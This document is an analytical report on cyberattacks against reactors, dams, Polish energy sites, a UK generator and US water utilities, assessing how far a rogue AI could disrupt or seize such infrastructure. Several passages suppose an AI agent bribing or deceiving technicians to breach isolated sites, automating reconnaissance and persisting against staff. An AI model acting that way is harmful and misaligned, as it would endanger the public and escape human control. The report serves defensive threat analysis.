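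Reactors are becoming more digital. In January 2026, the NRC (2026) approved the first major upgrade at an operating US plant that replaces several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Much of the fleet still runs on analogue controls, which malware cannot reprogram. Replacing them is reasonable because spare parts are hard to find and a digital safety system can stay isolated, but the plant will depend more on that isolation than before. Elsewhere, the NRC acknowledges that building cyber security into the design and licensing of safety systems is challenging for plant owners and its own staff.

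A reactor also needs more support to stay safe after shutdown than most machines do. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of full power, or about 180 megawatts in a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat. The plant has to remove that heat for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the cooling failed after a tsunami knocked out the backup power. An intruder who only shuts down a reactor causes a loss of electricity. To cause an accident, the intruder would also have to defeat the cooling and its backups while staff on site tried to keep them running.

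Chemical plants vary much more. Some processes stop safely when the valves close and the power goes off, while others need continued cooling or stirring to prevent a runaway reaction. The intrusion at the Saudi plant is the best public evidence that an intruder can reach a large chemical plant's safety system. Supervision is weaker than in nuclear power, at least in the United States. Congress let the main federal security programme for high-risk chemical sites lapse in July 2023 and had not revived it two years later.

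A dam cannot be switched off, because the river keeps flowing. Many large dams have an overflow spillway with no gate, which lets floodwater past whatever the computers do. Where gates matter, the reservoir usually provides a time margin. Suppose a river brings 500 cubic metres of water a second into a reservoir of 20 square kilometres, and nothing flows out. The level rises by

500 × 3,600 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.09 metres an hour,

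so with two metres to spare, staff have about 22 hours to open a gate by hand. A large flood or a small reservoir would shorten this considerably. Opening gates without warning is the more immediate danger, because people on the riverbank downstream may have only minutes.

Intruders did something similar on a small scale in April 2025, when they opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway. It released about 500 extra litres a second for four hours before anyone regained control, a total of 7.2 million litres, or roughly three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. The dam was small and its controls were reachable over the internet, so little can be inferred from the incident about large dams with staff on site.

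### Are isolated sites out of reach?

The US nuclear industry's association, NEI, thinks its plants are safe from digital threats. Its *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* cites their isolation from the internet and "layer upon layer of safety measures". Department of Justice indictments offer some support for this. They allege that Russian intelligence officers broke into the business network of a Kansas nuclear operator, where the computers had no direct connection to the control equipment. The department describes no effect on the reactor.

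Attackers can still reach an isolated site through the people and equipment that enter it. Suppliers deliver new equipment, technicians plug in maintenance laptops, and employees can be careless, deceived or bribed. The same indictments describe an earlier campaign, from 2012 to 2014, in which the officers hid malware in genuine software updates from makers of control systems, and customers installed it. Along with other methods, this put malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad. Sites with no internet connection also need updates, which someone has to bring in. Natanz shows that malware carried into an isolated site can do physical damage.

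Sites may also be less isolated than their owners believe. The Saudi plant had a secure network "on paper", in Gutmanis's words, but a badly configured firewall let the intruders through.

Defenders of isolation can answer that an intruder has to do more than get software inside. Without a live connection, the intruder can't see what happened, correct a mistake or react when operators intervene, so the software has to contain every decision in advance. Stuxnet's makers prepared for years, ran elaborate simulations and knew in detail how the centrifuges were connected. Even so, they broke only about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran replaced. NTI, a US organisation working on nuclear security, calls that type of centrifuge "fragile" and "antiquated".

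This answer is convincing about seizure, because an AI outside an isolated plant cannot keep control against the staff if it can neither see what is happening inside nor send commands. It is less convincing about sabotage, which may need to succeed only once. AI could shorten the years of study needed to prepare an attack, and software that makes more of its own decisions would need less direction from outside.

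Researchers disagree about how much such attacks can achieve. Lennart Maschmeyer, whose argument Aanonsen reviews, holds that attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where improving one tends to weaken the others. Jason Healey replies that attackers can hit many systems at once, and that past attacks look mild partly because states "haven't been willing to play for higher stakes". Both were writing about states. An AI acting on its own might be less restrained, but it would face the same trade-off.

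An AI acting only over networks would also need someone to carry its software into the isolated site. It could try to pay or deceive a technician, or tamper with an update at a supplier with an internet connection. The person carrying the software would not have to know it was there, as may have been the case at Natanz. Isolation forces the attacker to depend on people and gives defenders a chance to check what those people bring in, but it does not put a site completely out of reach.

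That protection lasts only while owners keep their sites isolated. The NRC's staff warn in *Cybersecurity Enhancements* that reactors may adopt remote access and autonomous operation, which could undermine security built around a closed perimeter. Owners may want autonomous systems to reduce staffing, and cloud services to manage important data across several sites. The NRC is researching how to make these changes safely. If owners adopt them, future reactors could have more connections for an intruder to use and fewer people on site to respond.

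## Poland's wind farms and heating plants, December 2025

Wind and solar farms already run with remote access and nobody on site, as the NRC's staff worry future reactors might. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 such farms in Poland, along with two plants that supply heat and electricity and a manufacturing company. No household lost heat or power. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published two detailed reports on the attacks. The first, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, likens the attacks to arson because the intruders' only aim was to destroy.

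### Thirty farms out of contact

A wind or solar farm sends its power through a small, unstaffed substation, which raises the voltage and feeds the regional grid. A controller there sends readings to the distribution operator, which runs the regional grid, and carries out the operator's instructions. The intruders wrecked these controllers and other equipment that links them to the operator. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating power.

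In two cases the intruders also disabled protective relays, the same type of device that attackers targeted in Kyiv in 2016. Generation continued because a protective relay only has to act when there is a fault.

CERT Polska says the intruders had enough access that they might also have interrupted generation. Nobody has established why they didn't. They may have cared more about wrecking equipment than about cutting power, or they may not have known the sites well enough. The second explanation fits Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, which says this kind of access could affect operations if attackers learned more about individual sites or reached many more of them at once. Many small farms share a standard setup, so what an attacker learns at one site may work at the next. AI could speed up that learning.

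Intruders had already taken control of a small Polish hydropower plant in August 2025. Turbine speed and water levels swung sharply and production stopped at times, according to Polish analysts cited by The Odessa Journal. An attempt in May had failed because the plant was not running.

### Remote control, generation and supply

Losing contact with a power station is much less serious than losing its power. A wind turbine's own controller turns the rotor into the wind and keeps the output within limits without outside instructions. The grid operator uses its link to the station to receive readings and occasionally to send orders, such as to produce less when a line is overloaded.

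Suppose the farms are producing 600 megawatts when contact with them is lost. They keep producing it, so supply still matches demand. If the intruders shut the farms down instead, the grid is 600 megawatts short within seconds, and other power stations have to make up the difference at once.

The loss of contact can still cause trouble later. If the wind picks up overnight while demand falls, the operator may want the farms to produce 200 megawatts less. Without contact, it has to turn down other power stations or send people to disconnect some of the farms. How long a grid can operate without remote control of its wind farms therefore depends on the weather and on how flexible its other power stations are.

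A grid can also lose generation without any customer losing supply. CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The affected capacity was about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 per cent of the country's output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, which draws on Dragos. The farms were probably producing less than 1.2 gigawatts, because wind farms seldom run at full capacity and solar panels generate little in late December.

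CERT Polska's finding applies only to the conditions on those days. According to Cyber Daily, Poland was lucky, since more than half of its grid runs on coal and lignite. A country that has replaced most of its coal plants with wind and solar has fewer heavy rotors to cushion a sudden loss of supply, so it depends more on batteries and other fast reserves.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in January that the system had never been at risk. But a senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. For the farms, CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk.

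### The two heating plants

The minister's figure matches the number of customers who get heat from the larger of the two plants. Both are combined heat and power plants, which burn fuel to generate electricity and pipe much of the leftover heat to homes.

Between March and July 2025, intruders in the larger plant's network stole data and took a close interest in its industrial controls. Intruders were active there again late in the year, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people. On 29 December they released software that erases files, and the plant's security software blocked it. ESET, which makes that security software, says the intruders rebuilt their program twice that day and that all three versions probably failed.

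The program probably could not have left half a million people without heat. ESET found nothing in it for attacking industrial equipment, though the intruders may have had other tools for that. Erasing computers had not been enough to cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 either. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska's figure is the number of customers the plant supplies with heat, not an estimate of how many would have lost it.

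The intruders got much further at the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Tusk had mentioned two heating plants in January, but CERT Polska published the details only in August, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about seven in the morning, the intruders stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine shut down, and so did the system that treats water for the plant's own use. By about half past seven, staff had begun to reset the controllers and reload their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

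Staff did all this without knowing about the attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the shutdown for information only. The remedy was the same in either case, but resetting the controllers deleted their logs, so investigators lost some evidence.

CERT Polska investigated the shutdown only because it knew of the other attacks that day. The Polish case suggests that operators elsewhere may have mistaken some attacks for ordinary faults. In Ukraine, SANS's investigators had been wary of the opposite error, blaming malware for an ordinary fault. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which The Record says goes well beyond what EU law requires.

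The password was meant to keep the operators from regaining control, but it worked only until they reset the controllers. This is weak evidence that staff could have beaten a more persistent intruder. The intruders remained active in the network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began, yet CERT Polska describes no second shutdown. They apparently checked the results, wrecked the device they had come in through, and left. An AI that wanted to keep the turbine stopped might have tried again. Staff would then have had good reason to suspect an attack and disconnect the plant from outside networks, which they could have done because they were on site.

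### A private network that operators trusted

CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had got into the smaller plant. It first suspected, wrongly, that someone had exposed a controller to the internet by mistake. The controller was connected to a private cellular network, which runs over ordinary mobile masts but admits only devices with the right SIM cards. The distribution operator used the network to communicate with equipment at many sites, and the industry generally regards such networks as isolated from the internet.

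The network was closed to outsiders, but its configuration let any device on it contact any other. The intruders had already broken into a wind farm on the network, and from there they could reach the heating plant, which had no other connection to the wind farm. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used a private cellular network in this way. It surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that the same configuration was common in Poland, and it believes the problem is widespread in other countries too.

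The Saudi plant's firewall did not separate its networks as intended. In Poland, the weakness was in a network that the heating plant did not run and may not have been able to inspect. A company with no internet-exposed equipment could still be only as well protected as the weakest wind farm on the same private network. Searches of the public internet for exposed controllers would miss this kind of connection.

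CERT Polska recommends that companies treat a private cellular network with as much suspicion as the internet if they can't check how its owner has set it up. It advises blocking contact between devices that don't need to communicate, limiting and monitoring traffic into the plant, and including these networks in security tests. Blocking contact between devices mostly means changing the network's configuration, so it should be much cheaper than replacing equipment at every site.

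The intruders reset or wrecked the equipment along their route to remove their traces. One router happened to run older software that kept its event log through the reset, according to The Record, and without that log the investigators could not have reconstructed the attack.

### The dispute over who did it

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the intruders used largely matched those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, among other names. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reports that Britain considers the group to be Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The US Justice Department had earlier charged officers of the same unit over the break-in at the Kansas nuclear operator.

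ESET attributed the file-erasing program with "medium confidence" to Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind the blackouts in Ukraine. It had found that the program resembled one Sandworm had used there. Dragos attributed the attack with "moderate confidence" to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's earlier programs but thought them too general to establish who was responsible.

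Both sides could be partly right. ESET's judgement covers only the erasing program. ESET did not see how the intruders first got in, and it says another group may have broken in first, as had happened in Ukraine earlier in 2025. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

In July 2026, Britain and the EU's member states formally attributed the attack to Centre 16. In its *Cyber / Russia* statement, the EU accuses Centre 16 of sabotaging "combined heating and power plants", in the plural, although CERT Polska named no culprit in its August report on the smaller plant. Russia denies such accusations. President Putin had called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless the month before the attribution, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

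The governments' attribution is in some ways more worrying, because Sandworm had been attacking power companies for a decade, whereas CERT Polska knew of no earlier public report of destruction by the FSB group. If the governments are right, a group known for its interest in energy companies has moved on to destructive attacks on them, and defenders can't assume that an intruder who has only collected information so far won't do the same.

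### Simple scripts, and one written by a language model

The destruction was at least partly automated. At the farms, the intruders' tools worked through the devices on a network in order, and if an attempt on one device failed, the tools did not try the rest in that part of the network. A person or a capable AI agent would probably have moved on to the next device, so this looks like the work of a fairly simple script.

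The timing of the intruders' changes to network equipment at the smaller heating plant shows that they had automated this step too. But they had spent about a week studying the plant beforehand, and they appear to have made some login attempts manually. They also failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because they had not prepared fully.

An AI agent could probably have done the week's work faster and corrected such mistakes. More of the plant might then have stopped, leaving staff more to restore. They would still have had their backups unless the agent had found and destroyed those too.

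CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the script that the intruders used to erase files at the manufacturing company. MITRE's *LazyWiper* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods and tools, says the same, citing a single source. People used AI here as a tool, and for a fairly easy task, since programmers have long been able to write file-erasing software without it. CERT Polska reports no use of AI at the farms or the heating plants.

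The script had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska could not use it to identify the intruders. Investigators often compare a new program with older ones, as ESET did with the program from the larger heating plant. If intruders have language models write more of their code, such comparisons will become less useful. AI-written code could therefore prolong uncertainty about whether a state or a rogue AI is responsible, which held up the players in RAND's exercise.

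### A British generator offline for four days

In Poland, most of the affected sites lost contact but kept generating. At a small British power station, the generator reportedly stopped in July 2026 and stayed offline for four days, though very little about that case is certain.

The UK government has confirmed that a cyber incident affected a small generator. Energy minister Michael Shanks wrote that "nobody lost power" and that the generator was "tiny" compared with what most people would call a power station (quoted in Envirotec, *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*, 2026). His department then briefed the heads of energy companies and sent them security advice.

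The other details come from press reports. On 22 August, the Telegraph reported the four-day outage and blamed hackers linked to Iran. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high, according to Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* points out that other newspapers relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so their coverage is weaker corroboration than it appears. Shanks did not comment on who was responsible or when and where the incident happened, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

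It is also not publicly known how the intruders got in, or whether they reached the generator's controls. They might have stopped the generator themselves, which would be disruption or command. Or the owner might have shut it down as a precaution after finding them on an office computer, in which case they might have had no more than access. James Griffiths, a former adviser at Britain's signals intelligence agency, told Zorz (2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*) that four days could count as a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Sabin discusses the case in an article about AI-assisted attacks on utilities, but there is no public evidence that the intruders used AI.

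If the site was a peaker plant, four days offline may have cost the grid almost nothing. Many such plants run for only a few hours a week. One that normally runs six hours a week would on average miss

6 × 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 hours

of generation in four days. The harm would be greater during a cold, windless week in winter, when the grid needs its backup plants, or if intruders stopped many of them at once.

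Rules written for large sites often don't cover small ones like these. The IET, a British engineering institution, cites a government source from the Telegraph's coverage as saying that the British incident did not have to be reported to the government because the generator was below the legal threshold. Britain's main cyber security regulations cover electricity generators only if their combined capacity exceeds 2 gigawatts or the regulator specially designates them, according to pv magazine's *UK defining stronger energy cybersecurity rules after Poland attack* (2026). The affected Polish sites had a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, so they would have fallen below that threshold even if a single company had owned them all.

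The thresholds leave out small generators for practical reasons. Dragos notes that small generators have tight budgets, and no single one matters much to the grid. But the thresholds don't account for an intruder who can attack dozens of similar sites on the same day. In August 2026, the government and the energy regulator Ofgem confirmed plans to set basic cyber security requirements for every company Ofgem licenses. The government aims to raise protection across the whole gas and electricity system by the end of 2030, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Many of the smallest generators don't need a licence, however, so the requirements may not apply to them.

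## Attacks on water systems in the United States, July 2026

Hackers attacked dozens of small American water utilities at almost the same time in late July 2026. On 26 and 27 July, they interfered with the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and suspicion quickly fell on Iranian hackers. Most residents noticed nothing, but a few places lost water pressure, flooded or had to boil their water.

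### From Braham to Clayton County

On the Monday morning, a water operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that intruders had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower. The town asked residents to use less water. Its mayor said that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, says that recovery took a couple of hours and that workers took manual control of the pump. Staff may have both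 restored the backup and run the pump manually. The water in the tower lasted until the plant restarted.

Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that crews kept the system running manually and restored the connections by Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained service after the attack affected their automated controls, though Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency.

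In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and officials told people to boil their water. This seems to be the Georgia attack in which intruders locked the operators out and shut down a pump station, and the water pressure fell. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rated that attack the most damaging in the country, but still only "medium", according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

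### Counting the attacks

The published totals measure different things. The CSIS tally that Small Wars Journal reproduces adds up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. Unnamed sources told CBS News of attacks in at least a dozen states. CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July.

Some headlines referred to those 100 systems as 100 utilities. One utility can own several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be smaller. But some small utilities may have mistaken an attack for an ordinary fault and never reported it, as staff at the Polish heating plant nearly did. Even 100 utilities would be fewer than one in a thousand of the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

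Minnesota's state IT agency called a system "impacted" once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service suffered. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said that all were operating safely (Casey, 2026, *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting hackers targeted water systems*).

Official descriptions of the harm are hard to reconcile. In an alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) said the activity had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". The FBI and EPA listed loss of pressure and flooding. Four weeks later, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that, according to CISA, no attack had caused significant disruption. These accounts can be compatible if "significant" means a long outage for many people. But SecureWorld also describes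 the attacks as mostly attempts at reconnaissance and access, which doesn't fit the FBI's account of utilities that had lost the use of their equipment.

In most of the cases with published details, the intruders caused disruption by changing passwords to keep operators out and altering network settings so that the controllers dropped off the network. This probably put the controllers out of the intruders' reach too, much as the intruders in Ukraine in 2015 gave up control when they wrecked the links to the substations. But at least one organisation found that someone had changed the programs in its controllers at several sites. Such changes can give intruders command of the equipment, though the FBI and EPA don't say what these ones did.

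Rob Lee, who runs Dragos and investigated the 2015 attack in Ukraine, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall operations being affected at so many targets at once.

### What decided the damage

Similar tampering had no noticeable effect in one town and led to a boil-water notice in another. The FBI and EPA found that the outcome depended on the equipment, its function, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. The most important factor was whether a controller only monitored equipment or also controlled it.

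If a controller that only monitors a tank stops reporting, the operators no longer know the water level, but they can send someone to read a gauge. This gives them time to respond, unless a pump elsewhere relies on the same reading. Losing a controller that runs a pump is more serious, because the pump may stop and let the tank drain, or keep running until the tank overflows. Operators have less time to respond at a sewage pumping station than at a water tower, because sewage keeps arriving and the pit that collects it is usually small.

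Water pressure matters as much as the amount of water stored. All water networks leak, and pressure in the pipes normally pushes water out through the cracks. When the pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep in. The utility then has to tell people to boil their water until laboratory tests show that it is safe, and a test for bacteria takes about a day. Even if a crew restarts the pumps within an hour, residents may therefore have to boil their water until the next day or later.

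Manual operation worked in Minnesota, but it is expensive to keep up. Suppose a utility has lost the readings from twelve sites and wants someone to check each of them every four hours. If a visit takes 20 minutes, including the drive, one round takes

12 × 20 = 240 minutes,

so somebody has to be on the road at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job covers about 40 of them, so this takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time workers. Cavendish, a town in Vermont whose operator McLaughlin interviewed, has two. A town that small has fewer sites to visit, but its operators also have to sleep.

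The attacks in Minnesota are the closest real test so far of what happens when many neighbouring utilities need their crews at once, and the utilities coped well. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* credits the quick use of manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe harm. However, the test was fairly mild, because it took place in summer with the electricity on, and the intruders don't appear to have come back after crews restored the controls.

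### One contractor, many towns

Small utilities rarely design their own control systems. They hire a contractor, called an integrator, who installs and programs the controllers and sets up remote access, often in much the same way for every customer. The FBI and EPA saw similarities between the systems that outside companies had set up for several victims, and warned that these similarities could help intruders repeat a successful attack at other utilities.

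In a hypothetical case, a contractor has set up the water systems of 40 towns identically, and an intruder needs three days to work out the first and ten minutes for each of the rest. All 40 would take three days and six and a half hours. If every system were different and took three days, the total would be 120 days. AI could shorten the 120 days considerably, but it would save little time when the systems are identical.

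The usual weak point in July was a cellular modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers were connected directly to one, with no firewall or gateway in between. A utility may not know it has such a modem. CISA warned that operators, vendors and integrators had installed some without documenting them, and that routine security scans can miss these. It advised even utilities with mature security programmes to check their outside connections again.

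One alternative the FBI and EPA suggest is a private cellular network, which would take the controllers off the public internet. Intruders reached the smaller Polish heating plant over this kind of network, so a utility that follows the advice should ask its provider whether different customers' devices can reach each other.

Shared contractors can slow the recovery too. If 30 towns had needed the same contractor on the same Monday, most would have had to wait. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing security information, advises utilities in *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) to keep their own copies of controller programs and not leave the only copy with the contractor. Braham had a backup and was running again within hours.

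In August, the water-sector supplier Micro-Comm disclosed a data breach and advised customers to change their passwords as a precaution. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company said the FBI had described the breach as opportunistic and not aimed specifically at Micro-Comm.

A shared setup might also explain why Minnesota had about two-thirds of the attacks in the CSIS tally. Small Wars Journal suggests a political motive, because the state matters in the 2026 elections and President Trump often blames its Democratic government for its problems. A shared setup seems more likely, because by most accounts the intruders targeted whatever exposed systems they found. Minnesota's share could also be higher if it investigated more thoroughly than other states. No published evidence settles the question.

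### The quieter attacks that came before

Four days before the Minnesota attacks, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies updated a warning about a less conspicuous campaign. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April, describes attacks since at least March on local government, water and energy organisations. Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The controllers it lists are different models from those in the July notice.

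At one organisation, the intruders loaded a program that kept the equipment doing its normal work but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found that intruders had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become dangerous without any alert to the operators. The intruders had also altered what operators saw on their screens.

This is more worrying than a lockout, though it produced fewer headlines, because staff who can't log in know at once that something is wrong and send a crew, while staff whose screens look normal have no reason to. At Natanz, managers blamed human error while their centrifuges broke. A backup made after the intruders changed the program may not help either, which is why the FBI and EPA advise checking backups before restoring them. The agencies report no injuries or broken equipment from the campaign. The mechanical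 protection described earlier would still work in a plant whose program had been changed, but a small waterworks may not have much of it.

### Who was responsible, and whether AI helped

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by 31 July, US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion. Slowik, who had reassessed the 2016 attack in Kyiv and now works at the data company Dataminr, was more specific, naming the cyber command of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US government had still not officially blamed anyone by 12 August.

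McLaughlin wrote on that date that no well-known Iranian group had taken credit, but CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers, a group with links to the IRGC, claimed the attacks as a warning and as retaliation. The claim may have come later. It isn't strong evidence in any case, because Iranian groups publicise attacks whose effects they have exaggerated or made up, as CSIS points out.

On 30 November, the security company Palo Alto Networks published the latest findings in a report on CyberAv3ngers. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) attributes the earlier attacks on US water utilities to the group and describes a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The campaign may not be all that new, because the dated activity summarized in *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (IntelFusions, 2026) runs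 only to June and so overlaps with the attacks in the joint advisory. The findings strengthen the case that this group attacked American utilities in 2026, but they don't establish who locked the operators out in Minnesota.

According to IntelFusions, the group spent 18 months renting and rotating more than 65 servers and equipping them with commercial engineering software. CSIS, however, says the attacks on the water sector were neither strategic nor well planned. Both descriptions could be accurate if the group prepared its tools carefully but attacked whatever systems were exposed.

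Analysts also disagree about what the attacks show about Iran's abilities. Small Wars Journal suggests that Iran may have held back and meant the attacks as a warning, or that they may have been close to the best it could do. CSIS doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, since the war has damaged their communications and split the regime. If Iran held back, the mild results are a poor guide to what a more determined attacker could do with the same access.

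There is no public evidence that the July intruders used AI. The FBI, EPA and CISA didn't mention it in their notices of 30 July, and IntelFusions describes people working by hand with standard engineering software. The August warning about AI-generated scripts concerned a different make of controller from the one in the FBI's July notice. Some press accounts merge the two alerts, which makes the July attacks look like an AI-assisted campaign. AI did technical work in the intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, but that was a separate case.

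OpenAI said in October 2024 that accounts associated with CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT for reconnaissance and for help with exploiting weaknesses and avoiding detection, according to Fixed Intel. The July 2026 attackers may also have used AI, but they didn't need it, because they targeted devices that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which still had the manufacturer's password. Dana Simberkoff, a risk officer at a software company, told SecureWorld that "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there".

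The July attacks are evidence that an AI acting on its own could break into water systems and disrupt them. A capable agent could very probably have done what these intruders did, and faster. It would then have met the same obstacle they did, because workers in Braham could reach the pump in person.

### Earlier attacks on water

The July attacks resemble several earlier ones in how they ended.

| Case | What the intruder reached | What changed physically | How long | What ended it |
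|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 (disputed) | Reportedly an operator's screen at the treatment plant | A chemical setting rose, but the water did not change | Minutes | The operator reset it |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023 | A controller at a pumping station | A pump reportedly stopped | No major disruption | Staff switched to manual operation |
| Muleshoe, Texas, 2024 | The controls of a water tank | The tank overflowed | 30 to 45 minutes | Staff disconnected the system and ran it by hand |
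| Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | A valve control at a small dam | Extra water flowed out | Four hours | Staff regained control |
| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | The controls of the well and treatment plant | The plant stopped | 90 minutes to a few hours | Staff isolated the system and restarted the plant |

The Aliquippa attack was part of a wider campaign in which CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. The group targeted controllers made by an Israeli company and left an anti-Israel message on the screens. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* calls the campaign global and probably opportunistic. The campaign's most serious known effect was in Ireland, where an attack on a water utility left people without water for two days, according to Fixed Intel. That is far longer than any publicly reported outage from July 2026.

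A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video that appeared to show someone changing the settings of the tank in Muleshoe. Mandiant later found links between the group and Sandworm, the unit behind the blackouts in Ukraine. If Sandworm was involved, an experienced team chose a very easy target.

The Oldsmar hack was for a while the best-known attack on a water system. In February 2021, the county sheriff announced that someone had taken over an operator's screen and raised the setting for lye from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Lye is a caustic chemical that waterworks use in small doses to control acidity. The operator saw the change and reversed it. The sheriff said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the problem.

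Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence that outsiders can poison a water supply. Poisoning remains a concern, since CSIS lists an attempt in 2020 to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water. But the capacity of a plant's dosing pumps and its stock of each chemical limit how much an attacker could add. Chris Hughes, one of Cavendish's two operators, worries more about someone bursting a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate.

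Some attempts have failed because of luck. In 2016, the US Justice Department charged Iranian hackers over an intrusion at a small dam near New York City. The intruder could not have moved the dam's gate remotely, because workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance.

### Small utilities and weak rules

The American water supply is extremely fragmented, so no single intrusion can cut off a large part of the country. But it also means that a town of 1,700 people has to defend itself against a foreign military with whatever staff and money it has. Hughes told McLaughlin it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and his town's water.

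The equipment is hard to keep secure even when the staff know what to do. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, said that before a waterworks can update a controller, the manufacturer has to certify the fix, and the plant may have to stop while someone installs it. Some devices have no fix. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, has kept internet-connected controls out of his system because he thinks keeping them secure would cost too much.

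Federal rules require little of small utilities. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to prepare an emergency plan. Braham is below that threshold. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of waterworks. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two industry groups, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. They objected that the EPA had bypassed the normal rulemaking process and that small utilities would have to pay for it. A court suspended the requirement that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, about six weeks before the attack on Aliquippa.

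It is hard to say how much the inspections would have helped. An inspector with a checklist could easily have missed an undocumented modem. But asking every utility whether it had changed its default passwords would at least have addressed one of the weaknesses that intruders used in 2026.

Money is a large part of the problem, and small utilities can't raise much of it themselves. Lee imagined asking customers to pay 15 cents more on their water bills. If Braham has 700 customers who pay monthly, that brings in

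700 × 0.15 × 12 = $1,260 a year,

which wouldn't pay a specialist for more than a few days. The same 15 cents from 120 million households would raise about $216 million a year, enough for shared teams that could look after thousands of small systems. Lee doubted that another attack would be enough to bring this about without leadership from senior officials.

### Help since August

*What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support for stricter oversight and more funding. The American Water Works Association, which had opposed the 2023 requirement, asked Congress for more federal cyber security funding. On 21 August, CISA published instructions to help utilities find their exposed equipment, and the EPA offers them technical assistance.

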